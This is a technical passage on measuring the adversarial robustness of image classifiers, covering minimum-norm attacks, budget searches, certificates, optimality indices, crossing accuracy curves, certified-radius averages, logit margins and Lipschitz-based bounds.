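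An evaluator can still use such an attack by running it at several budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts at 1/255 for the ℓ∞ norm. It doubles the budget when the attack fails and halves it when the attack succeeds, until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds. It then runs a binary search between the two.

Suppose the attack can fool the model on an image only with a perturbation budget of 2.6/255 or more. It fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255. The binary search then tries 3/255 (success), 2.5/255 (failure), 2.75/255 (success) and so on. After ten runs in all, the smallest budget that has worked is about 2.61/255.

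The ten runs share 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward pass (which computes the logits) and each backward pass (which computes the gradient) as one query. Each run therefore gets about 100 gradient steps. The search also relies on the attack failing only when no perturbation within the limit would succeed. If the true distance is 1.2/255 but an unlucky starting point makes the attack fail at 2/255, the search never tries a limit below 2/255 again.

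### An attack that adjusts its radius

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation in a single run. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called FMN, which keeps a separate radius for each image and changes it at every step. The radius limits the size of the perturbation, as the budget does in PGD.

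FMN follows the true class's lead, L, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. L is negative once the model is wrong. The attack starts with no perturbation and a radius of zero, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute L and its gradient g at the current image.
2. If the model is still right and the attack has never succeeded on this image, set the radius to the current perturbation's size plus L/‖g‖.
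3. If the model is right but the attack has succeeded before, widen the radius by a factor of 1 + γ.
4. If the model is wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then shrink the radius by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation if that is smaller.
5. Move the perturbation a short way in the direction that lowers L. Pull it back inside the radius if it has left it, and return any invalid pixel values to the valid range.

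The estimate in step 2 treats the network as linear near the image. For an ℓ∞ perturbation, ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, as in the calculation for PGD. With a lead of 6 and a sum of 1,000, the estimate is 0.006, or about 1.5/255. Göpfert and colleagues state that the same formula gives the exact distance for a linear classifier with two classes. The estimate can be far off for a deep network, but the error doesn't enter the result because FMN only saves perturbations that have fooled the model.

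Once the attack has succeeded, steps 3 and 4 keep the perturbation near the boundary between right and wrong answers. Suppose γ is 0.05 and the model is wrong at 2/255. The radius shrinks to 1.9/255. If the model is wrong there too, the radius shrinks to 1.805/255. If the model is right at 1.805/255, the radius widens to about 1.895/255, just under the best result so far. As the perturbation crosses back and forth, it moves along the boundary towards a point closer to the original input.

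FMN makes these swings smaller over time. At step k of K it uses

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

which starts near γ₀, falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and ends at γ_K. The length of the moves in step 5 follows the same schedule. The attack settles at a point that is closer than its neighbours on the boundary, but another part of the boundary may be closer still. Starting again from elsewhere helps with this. Carlini and colleagues note that random starting points can reduce the perturbation needed by 10%.

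Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other minimum-norm attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. FMN found smaller perturbations in less time in the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and did about as well as the best alternative in ℓ2. They did not include a fixed-budget attack with a search over budgets, which is a strong competitor in ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues therefore turned APGD, the fixed-budget attack used in AutoAttack, into a minimum-norm attack called APGDmin. It sets its initial radius with the same linear estimate as FMN and shrinks or widens it by similar rules. It updates the perturbation as APGD does and scales the step size with the radius. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and restart from the best perturbation found so far. When a selection procedure divided 12,000 queries per image among several ℓ∞ attacks, it allocated 7,500 to versions of APGDmin.

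### Upper bounds and certificates

Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a smaller successful perturbation may exist. An accuracy curve built from these distances can therefore lie above the true curve but never below it. If an evaluator uses more queries, or adds another attack and keeps the smaller distance for each image, the curve can only move down or stay the same.

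A lower bound on the minimal distance requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a certain size fools the classifier on a given image. If a certificate covers 1/255 and an attack succeeds at 3/255, the minimal distance lies between the two. Certificates can also prove that one model is more robust than another on an image, if the certified size for the first exceeds the distance an attack found for the second. Without certificates, the evaluator is comparing two upper bounds, and a better attack could reverse their order.

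Certificates are hard to get. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a successful perturbation exists within a budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which use only sums, multiplication by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and proving that no such perturbation exists is similarly hard. These are worst-case results, and some networks are easier. But Carlini and colleagues observe that verifying even a modestly sized network is often impractical, and that current methods tend to work only on networks designed for them.

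Marro and Lombardi measured the error in attack distances on small networks, where exact distances can be computed. They ran seven attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and kept the smallest distance for each image. These distances were on average between 2.04% and 4.65% too large. An error of that size would hardly affect a tenfold difference like the one between the two classifiers above. Nobody can run the same check on large networks, though, and gradient masking could make the error much bigger.

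### Scoring attacks against the best known distances

Cinà and colleagues did not have exact distances, so they compared attacks with one another. They tested 102 implementations of published attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Their software counted the queries. It also kept the smallest successful perturbation each attack found, because many implementations return only the last one. For each image, they took the smallest distance any attack found. These distances give the lowest accuracy curve the whole collection can produce.

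They then score each attack by how close its own curve comes to this one. Scionis and colleagues call the score the Attack Optimality Index:

score = (A₀ · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ · ε_min − area under the best curve)

A₀ is clean accuracy, ε_min is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas cover budgets from zero to ε_min. The product A₀ · ε_min is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds within that range. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1.

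Suppose the five distances from the earlier example (0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 3) are the best known, and a second attack finds 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The areas are 1.1 and 1.4, and A₀ · ε_min is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. The second attack's score is (2.4 − 1.4)/(2.4 − 1.1), about 77%.

One very robust image can change the score a lot. If the last distance were 30 instead of 3 for both attacks, the score would rise to about 98%, even though the second attack would still double the distance on two of the five images. So a score close to 100% doesn't mean that each distance is within a few per cent of the best one.

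The table gives the best average scores on CIFAR-10 for minimum-norm attacks and for fixed-budget attacks with a search over budgets.

| Norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Score (%) | Best fixed-budget attack | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | PGD-ℓ0 | 66.7 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD-ℓ1 | 90.9 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | APGD | 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | APGD, targeted | 97.6 |

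Neither fixed-budget nor minimum-norm attacks are better in every norm. In ℓ∞, the top four attacks are all fixed-budget, and FMN isn't in the top five. In ℓ0, minimum-norm attacks are far ahead. No attack reaches 100% in any norm, so each misses some small perturbation that another finds.

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues found that APGD's score in the ℓ1 norm was 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with another library's version. That version restarted the attack five times by default and used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets, so it would make a model look much more robust than it is.

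The score also depends on which attacks are in the collection. If they all miss a small perturbation, the best curve will not include it. Both groups used only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are unreliable for defences that mask gradients. For such models, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions. It often finds distances as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

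### Checking a curve

A curve built from distances should agree with a separate fixed-budget test. Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, on 10,000 test images for each of their models, with no limit on the perturbation. They compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had distances above 8/255 with robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 8/255. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and by 0.48 for models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

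This is good agreement for models with 50% or 60% robust accuracy, although FAB is part of AutoAttack, so the two measurements aren't fully independent. For models with zero robust accuracy, the test is much too easy to pass. If every true distance is 1/255 and an attack reports 7/255 for every image, both methods still give 0% at 8/255. Checking a weak model properly requires a fixed-budget attack at a budget where the model still classifies some images correctly, such as the model's median distance.

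Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that don't require a second attack. One is to confirm that accuracy never rises as the budget grows. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA did rise. This check is useful when the evaluator runs a separate fixed-budget attack at each budget. A curve made by counting the images with d(x) > ε always passes, however poor the attack, because that count can't increase with ε.

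For a curve of that kind, the right-hand end is more revealing. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy must reach zero. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of an attack called BB fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 38% to 43% of images without any limit, which points to a fault in the attack or in how it was run. (The program that answers "cat" to everything is a genuine exception.)

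If such an attack fails on an image, the evaluator should treat that image's distance as larger than any found and report the median, as with query counts.

Some reported minimal distances are too large to be correct. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of solid grey, so the minimal distance can't exceed 0.5 for any image whose class differs from the one the model gives solid grey. For handwritten digits, Carlini and colleagues point out that the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a reported median minimal distance above 9 must be wrong.

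### What a distance leaves out

The minimal distance depends only on the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Two images may both have a minimal distance of 2/255, but at a budget of 3/255, nearly every perturbation of the first might be harmless while half of those of the second cause an error. An attack that follows gradients could fool the model on either image, but random noise would often fool it on the second and almost never on the first.

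The distance also doesn't depend on which wrong label the model gives. Calling a German shepherd a Doberman counts the same as calling it a lorry, if the two errors need perturbations of the same size. The distance doesn't show how confident the model can become in a wrong answer either, because the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the boundary, where the wrong class is barely ahead of the right one. A slightly larger perturbation might leave that lead almost unchanged on one model and make another completely confident in the wrong answer.

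## Comparing models by the whole accuracy curve

An evaluator who has the minimal distance for every test image can compare two models at every perturbation budget. If model A's accuracy curve stays above model B's until both reach zero, A has the larger mean distance and none of its percentiles is smaller than B's, so choosing a different budget or summary can't reverse the ranking.

Scionis and colleagues save computing time by rejecting candidate models early. In ℓ∞, one candidate's curve after 4,000 queries per image was already below an established model's curve after 12,000. They reject the candidate at that point, with a third of the queries, because more queries can only lower its curve. The rejection is final only for that set of attacks, because a new attack that works well on the established model could lower that model's curve too.

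### Where curves cross

Risse and colleagues ran PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same layers but different training. Their table gives the robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
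| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

KW, named after Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, trains a network to minimize a provable bound on its worst-case loss. MMR pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV does this for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms together.

Adversarial training has the lowest error of all at 1/255, but at 8/255 it has the highest of the four defended networks, 19 percentage points worse than KW. It is in last place by only one percentage point (0.92 against 0.91), which a slightly better attack could reverse, but the gap with KW is much too large to dismiss that way. Reporting only the error at 1/255 would favor adversarial training, while reporting only the error at 4/255 would favor KW.

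Risse and colleagues found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only a single budget and five examined the full range of budgets.

*Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* suggests that the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may be another case of crossing curves. An ordinary network is more accurate than a defended one at a budget of zero but less accurate at the usual budget, so their curves cross. The CLIP models fit this pattern, with undefended CLIP leading FARE by 12 points on clean images and trailing it by 19 at 1/255.

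### A theorem about budgets chosen in advance

Testing at several budgets doesn't guarantee that we can rank models consistently. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of positive budgets that don't overlap, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower robust error at every budget in one set, and the second has lower robust error at every budget in the other.

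Their construction needs only a number line. In a small version, both classifiers assign class 1 to numbers at or above a threshold and class 0 to numbers below it. The threshold is −5 for the first classifier and 5 for the second. Of the four points in class 0, two are 1.5 below the first threshold and two are 3.5 below it. Of the three points in class 1, one is 0.5 above the second threshold and two are 2.5 above it. Both classifiers label all seven points correctly.

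An attacker who can move a point by at most 4 can push class 0 points past −5 but never as far as 5, so these points can fool only the first classifier. In the same way, the class 1 points can fool only the second. Each classifier's curve therefore depends on its own group of points, and whoever designs the data can place the drops anywhere:

| Budget | First classifier, correct out of 7 | Second classifier, correct out of 7 |
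|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

The theorem shows what is possible with data made for the purpose. Only experiments like the one on CIFAR-10 can show how often the curves of real networks cross.

Two accuracy curves can cross in one norm but not in another, even for linear classifiers. An image's distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary is the absolute value of the classifier's output divided by a measure of the weights' size. That measure is the sum of the absolute weights in ℓ∞ and the Euclidean length of the weights in ℓ2. If one classifier has weights (1, 0), both measures are 1, so its distances are the same in both norms. If a second has weights (1, 1), the measures are 2 and 1.41, so its ℓ2 distances are 1.41 times its ℓ∞ distances. If the ℓ∞ distances of two images are 1 and 3 for the first classifier and 0.8 and 2 for the second,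 the first is at least as accurate at every perturbation size. In ℓ2 the distances are 1 and 3 for the first and 1.13 and 2.83 for the second, so the curves cross.

Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal between two real networks. The network that combined MMR with adversarial training was more robust than the MMR-UNIV network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

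### Mean and median

Many people want one number per model, and when curves cross, different numbers can favour different models. Take two models tested on the same five images, with these minimal distances in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 1, 1, 2, 4
- Model B: 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5

Models A and B both have 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. A is more robust by mean distance, which equals the area under the curve (1.6 for A and 1.2 for B), but B is more robust by median distance (1 for A and 1.5 for B).

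Both answers are valid because the better model depends on the attack budget. At budgets from 1/255 to just under 1.5/255, B keeps 80% accuracy and A keeps 40%. From 1.5/255, B has zero accuracy, while A stays at 40% until 2/255 and then at 20% until 4/255. B is therefore the better choice if the expected budget is 1.2/255, and A is better if it is 3/255.

The median doesn't change if A's last distance rises from 4 to 40, so it resists outliers but also hides real improvements on the more robust half of the images. It is also useless for models that misclassify more than half of the clean images, because each misclassified image has a distance of zero, which makes the median zero too. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this was true of the ALP model for ImageNet, which classified 49.0% of clean images correctly.

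### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank models by area. Because areas in units of pixel change or ℓ2 length are hard to read, they divide each one by a common reference area. For every test image, they take the largest minimal distance that any model in their collection achieved. These distances define an imaginary model, as robust on each image as the best real one, whose curve they call the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then:

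DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

Both areas cover budgets from zero to the point where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. For models A and B, the frontier distances are 0, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 4, with a mean of 1.8. A's index is 1.6/1.8, or 89%, and B's is 1.2/1.8, or 67%.

The index ranks models in the same order as the mean distance, since every model has the same denominator. Adding a model to the collection changes the scores but not the order of the models already in it. If a third model with distances 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3 is added to A and B, the frontier's mean rises to 2.6, so A's score falls to 62% and B's to 46%.

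Scores can also rise even when the model hasn't changed. Under ℓ0, one CIFAR-10 model's index rose from 60.8% with 4,000 attack queries per image to 64.6% with 12,000. Its distances can't have grown, so the frontier's area must have shrunk by a larger proportion.

The index removes the choice of a budget, which affects the ranking considerably in Scionis and colleagues' data. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. They don't list the ten budgets, but they show one reversal that happens only beyond 0.5, the usual budget. At 0.5, a model trained in ℓ∞ had 71.1% accuracy and a model trained in three norms had 58.9%. The second model overtook the first at larger budgets, and its index is slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. A third model, trained in ℓ1, ranked 14th at 0.5 but ranks third by the index.

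For ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two places, but Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of ℓ∞ curves crossing beyond the usual budget of 4/255. So most of the movement must have happened below 4/255, unless it came from ties at large budgets where several models had reached zero accuracy.

This evidence about collapsed models is indirect, because developers had trained all 30 models to withstand attacks in some norm, and 27 of them kept at least 27% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget. The other three are the CIFAR-10 classifiers with 0.0% accuracy and very different areas, and their ranking by area is the same in all four norms.

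The index still depends on the norm. The model that ranks first in ℓ∞ ranks 16th of the 20 in ℓ2, so anyone reporting a single "robustness score" would have to specify the norm.

### A few very robust images

The mean distance gives a lot of weight to outliers, which is a serious problem for models with near-zero accuracy. Suppose model C has a distance of 1/255 on all of 1,000 images, while model D has 0.5/255 on 990 of them and 60/255 on the other ten. D fails at half the perturbation size on 99% of the images, but its mean distance is higher, at 1.095/255 compared with 1/255 for C. D also has 1% accuracy at 8/255, where C has zero.

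Researchers on certified robustness have already seen what happens when a field competes on such an average. Randomized smoothing is a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning class on a share p of all noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than this radius can change the winner:

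certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the metric because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising an image's p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7 to its radius. Raising another image's p from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, although it changes that image from misclassified to correctly classified.

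They give an example with two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, so p is 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest. The other has p = 0.9 on every image. Evaluators can only estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, and the certificate has to allow for sampling error:

| Noisy copies per image | Same answer always | p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
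| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of copies increases, the classifier that ignores its input scores higher than the other classifier, then lower, then higher again. Above 200 copies it always scores higher. At the standard 100,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8, so the classifier that ignores its input averages about 1.9, while the other classifier's average can't exceed 1.28.

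Real training methods show the same bias. Sun and colleagues compared plain training on noisy images with a method they built to neglect difficult ones. It drops images with a low p partway through training, samples the easy ones more often, and looks for noise that still fools the network on them. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at σ = 0.5:

| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
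|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The average radius rises by 35%, while accuracy at radius 0 falls by more than nine points. The neglectful method had the highest average of all the methods Sun and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 at each of three noise levels, though by tiny margins at two of them. They accept that the newer methods certify more images at large radii, and the table shows a big gain there, but the average doesn't show the accompanying loss at small radii.

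Only part of this critique applies to distances found by attacks, which don't come from a vote share and so aren't affected by the steepness of Φ⁻¹. But these distances have no ceiling like 3.8σ and are limited only by the range of valid pixel values, so there is more room for outliers like D's. The crossing in the table could appear under any average.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p. They would call one model better in every certification setting only if it has more images above every value of p from 0.5 to 1. This is the same strict standard as requiring that the curves don't cross.

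### Models that are right for the wrong reason

A program that answers "cat" to every picture stays at 10% accuracy however strong the attack, so the area under its curve is infinite unless the evaluator sets a maximum attack strength. Sun and colleagues prove the equivalent result for smoothing. With enough noisy copies of each picture, a classifier that always predicts one class can reach any average certified radius.

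The range of pixel values sets one natural stopping point, because no ℓ∞ perturbation can exceed 255/255. Up to that point, the program's area is 10% of 255/255, or 25.5/255. By comparison, the largest median distance that Dong and colleagues found under BIM among their eight CIFAR-10 classifiers was 0.037, about 9.4/255. The program would also spoil every other model's score in the Defense Optimality Index, because the frontier would never reach zero.

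Measuring the area only up to a smaller budget may still rank a weak model below the program, which is right on 10% of the images at every budget. Suppose the weak model has 90% clean accuracy and fails at 0.5/255 on every image it initially gets right. Its area is 0.9 × 0.5/255, or 0.45/255. With a cut-off at 8/255, the program has a larger area, 0.8/255. The weak model has the larger area only for cut-offs below 4.5/255. The median perturbation needed to make each model fail ranks the weak model higher, because it is 0.5/255 for that model and zero for the program, which is wrong on 90% of the images before any attack.

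*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises the related objection that areas don't compare fairly across models with different clean accuracies, because the area depends on where the curve starts. This is correct. A misclassified image adds nothing to the area, so the area equals clean accuracy multiplied by the mean distance of the correctly classified images.

Dividing the area by clean accuracy creates a worse problem than the one it is meant to fix, because a model can then raise its score by misclassifying more images. Model A has four correctly classified images with a mean distance of 2/255. If A is changed so that it misclassifies the two images at distance 1/255, the mean of the remaining two is 3/255. The divided score rises by half, while the undivided area falls from 1.6/255 to 1.2/255. It is better to report the undivided area with clean accuracy beside it.

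### Budgets too large to matter

The area under an accuracy curve counts an advantage at a perturbation budget of 40/255 as much as an equal advantage at 1/255. Two of Dong and colleagues' classifiers show why this can mislead. Under white-box attack, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, is more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so their curves cross. However, 0.15 is past 0.135, the budget at which some CIFAR-10 images of different classes can each be perturbed into the same image. A reader who cares about faint changes can ignore the difference at 0.15.

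An evaluator can measure the area under the accuracy curve only up to the largest budget that matters, which is the same as replacing every distance above that cut-off with the cut-off itself. For models A and B, a cut-off at 1.5/255 gives mean distances of 1.0/255 and 1.2/255, so B is ahead. At 2/255 they tie at 1.2/255, and at 3/255 A leads by 1.4/255 to 1.2/255. The evaluator must again choose a budget, but the choice affects the result less than before, because an average over a range of budgets changes gradually as the cut-off moves. Accuracy at a single budget can change abruptly, as B's does when it falls from 80% to zero at 1.5/255.

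The usual budget isn't always a good cut-off. Liang and colleagues studied an ImageNet model trained against perturbations limited in perceptual distance, which compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. The model's developers had used a budget of 0.5, but a stronger search found much smaller successful perturbations for all 85 images tested. A cut-off at 0.5 would therefore include a wide range of budgets where accuracy on those images is zero. Including that range doesn't change the area under the curve, but accuracy at 0.5 alone couldn't show how the model compares with another whose accuracy is also zero there.

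Developers can also train a model for whatever budget the evaluator picks. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1 on two datasets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Both curves change slope at about 0.1. The researchers suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just past the evaluated budget, which lowers the reported error without making the model much more robust to larger perturbations. They call this a possible sign of overfitting, since the change in slope could have other causes. It would not be visible in a score at 0.1 or in the area under the curve up to 0.1.

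Scionis and colleagues propose an area-based ranking, but they advise people choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for their use. For collapsed models, this includes considering whether the smallest budgets matter. Much of such a model's area can lie below 1/255, where perturbations are too small for ordinary image files to store. If the attacker has to submit an image file, A's distances effectively become 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and B's become 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 or more, because the file can't store a change of 1.5 levels. The mean is then 1.6 for A and at least 1.6 for B, so A no longer leads.

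## Margins between the class scores

Finding minimal distances takes thousands of queries per image, while computing an image's logits takes only one run of the classifier. The logits also keep changing after accuracy has reached zero. On one attacked image the wrong class may be ahead by 0.1, and on another by 30. The true class's lead over its closest rival, which the minimum-norm attack FMN also follows, is called the logit margin. For an image x with true class y:

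m(x) = the logit of y − the highest logit of any other class

It is negative when the classifier is wrong. (Top-k accuracy has its own version, which compares the true class with a lower-placed rival.)

The margin means different things on clean and attacked images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines it at the original image and describes using it to choose which training images to attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) computes it at perturbed images, with the sign reversed, to record whether a perturbation has fooled the model. The clean margin is the lead an attack has to remove, but it doesn't show how large a perturbation that takes.

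### From margin to distance in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the size of the weights gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that reduces the margin to zero. For example, suppose a classifier with two classes and two input values has a margin of 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, which equals 5 at some input. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the attacker needs the smallest perturbation for which this sum is −5.

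In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker lowers both values by the same amount t. The margin falls by 7t, so the distance is 5/7. In ℓ2, the best direction is straight against the weights, which have length √(3² + 4²) = 5. A move of length t lowers the margin by 5t, so the distance is 1 and the perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8). In ℓ1, the attacker changes only the second value, which has the larger weight, and the distance is 5/4. In general:

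distance = margin / dual norm of the weights

The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the weighted sum. Here it is 7 for ℓ∞ perturbations, 5 for ℓ2 and 4 for ℓ1.

Multiplying every logit by ten does not change the class the classifier predicts for any input, so its accuracy stays the same at every budget. The margin rises to 50, the weights become (30, 40), and their dual norms become 70 and 50, but the distances are still 5/7 and 1. Multiplying a network's last layer by ten therefore raises its margins tenfold without making it more robust.

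Converting logits to probabilities doesn't help. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives the true class a probability of 99.3%, and a margin of 50 gives it a probability about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1.

Real networks differ a lot in the size of their margins. For each of their adversarially trained models, Ngnawé and colleagues found the logit margin below which 95% of vulnerable images fell, counting an image as vulnerable if its distance to the decision boundary was at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this threshold was 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another of the same design, so an image with a margin of 5 would look safe on the first and vulnerable on the second. The network with the smaller margins was more robust, with 51.06% accuracy under attack compared with 36.91% for the other.

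With more than two classes, a lower-scoring class may be easier to reach than the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails the true class by 5 and the difference between their weights is (3, 4). A third class trails the true class by 6, with a weight difference of (6, 8). The logit margin is 5, but the ℓ2 distance is 1 to the runner-up and 0.6 to the third class.

### Rescaled margins

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, remove the scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is the loss that APGD-DLR maximises in AutoAttack:

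DLR = −(margin) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the true class has a logit of 9 and the other two classes have logits of 4 and −1, the DLR is −5/10, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −50/100, which is the same. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 for correctly classified images and is positive only for misclassified ones.

The margin between class scores works well as an attack loss. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the plain margin and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

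But the DLR doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary. If the third logit in the example rises from −1 to 3, the DLR goes from −0.5 to −0.83, although the boundary with the runner-up may not have moved. Two linear classifiers can also give an image the same logits, and therefore the same DLR, when one has weights twice as large and a different constant term to compensate. The image is then half as far from the boundary of the classifier with the larger weights.

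### Lipschitz bounds

Converting a margin to a distance requires dividing it by how fast the margin can change as the input changes. In a deep network, this rate varies from input to input, and it can't be calculated from the last layer's weights alone, because they determine only how the logits respond to the previous layer's output.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) divides margins by last-layer weights in a network that scores 312 attributes of a bird, such as a curved beak, and then predicts the species from those scores. Sridhar reports that a new training method raised the smallest change in attribute scores needed for a successful attack from 0.46 to over 4,200. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, about 17.7, apart. This means 4,200 can't be the size of any change an attacker could make to the scores, and it isn't a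 distance in pixels either.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If no perturbation can change the true class's lead over any other class by more than K times the perturbation's size, then a perturbation smaller than m/K can't remove a margin of m. So m/K is a certified lower bound on the minimal distance. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) showed how to compute these certified bounds efficiently for large networks and how to train networks to have larger ones.

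Some methods limit the change in the whole list of logits rather than the change in the margin m between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. If the list of logits has Lipschitz constant K, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the safe radius as m/(√2·K) for ℓ2 and m/(2K) for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius has a factor of 2 because the true class's logit can fall while another class's logit rises, each by up to K times the size of the perturbation, so the margin can shrink by up to 2K times that size.

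Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and K by ten, so the bound, which is the margin divided by K, stays the same. The bound can still be far too small. Suppose the margin is 5 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance within 5 units of the image, but by up to 100 per unit far from it. K must be 100 to hold for every input, which gives a bound of 0.05, although the true distance is at least 5.

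A local K, which covers only inputs within ε of the image, gives a better bound. But ε and K depend on each other, because a larger region may contain steeper places. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) therefore searches for the largest ε at which the guarantee still holds. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating the local K is hard in general.

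In principle, Lipschitz bounds could be excellent. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that if inputs of different classes are at least c apart, some function has a certificate of c/2 around each input. By the halfway argument, no classifier can do better for both images when two of different classes are exactly c apart. The paper also argues that the available training methods underfit, so their networks fall far short of this limit.

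For two weak models, a larger Lipschitz bound is poor evidence of greater robustness. One model may have the larger bound only because its K is less of an overestimate.

### The CLEVER score

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the local K from samples instead of proving a limit on it. Their score, CLEVER, comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It works as follows for one image and one wrong class:

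1. Draw many random points within a radius R of the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the true class's lead over the wrong class, and take its dual norm.
3. Record the largest value in each batch of points.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of K.
5. Divide the lead at the original image by this estimate.

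The untargeted score is the smallest result over all the wrong classes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a widely used software library, notes that the score can't exceed R, because the samples don't show how steep the network is beyond that distance. If R is too small, two models can both score R even when their distances differ.

For the linear classifier above, every sampled gradient is (3, 4), so the CLEVER score in ℓ2 is exactly 1 when R is at least 1. Rescaling the logits does not change the score.

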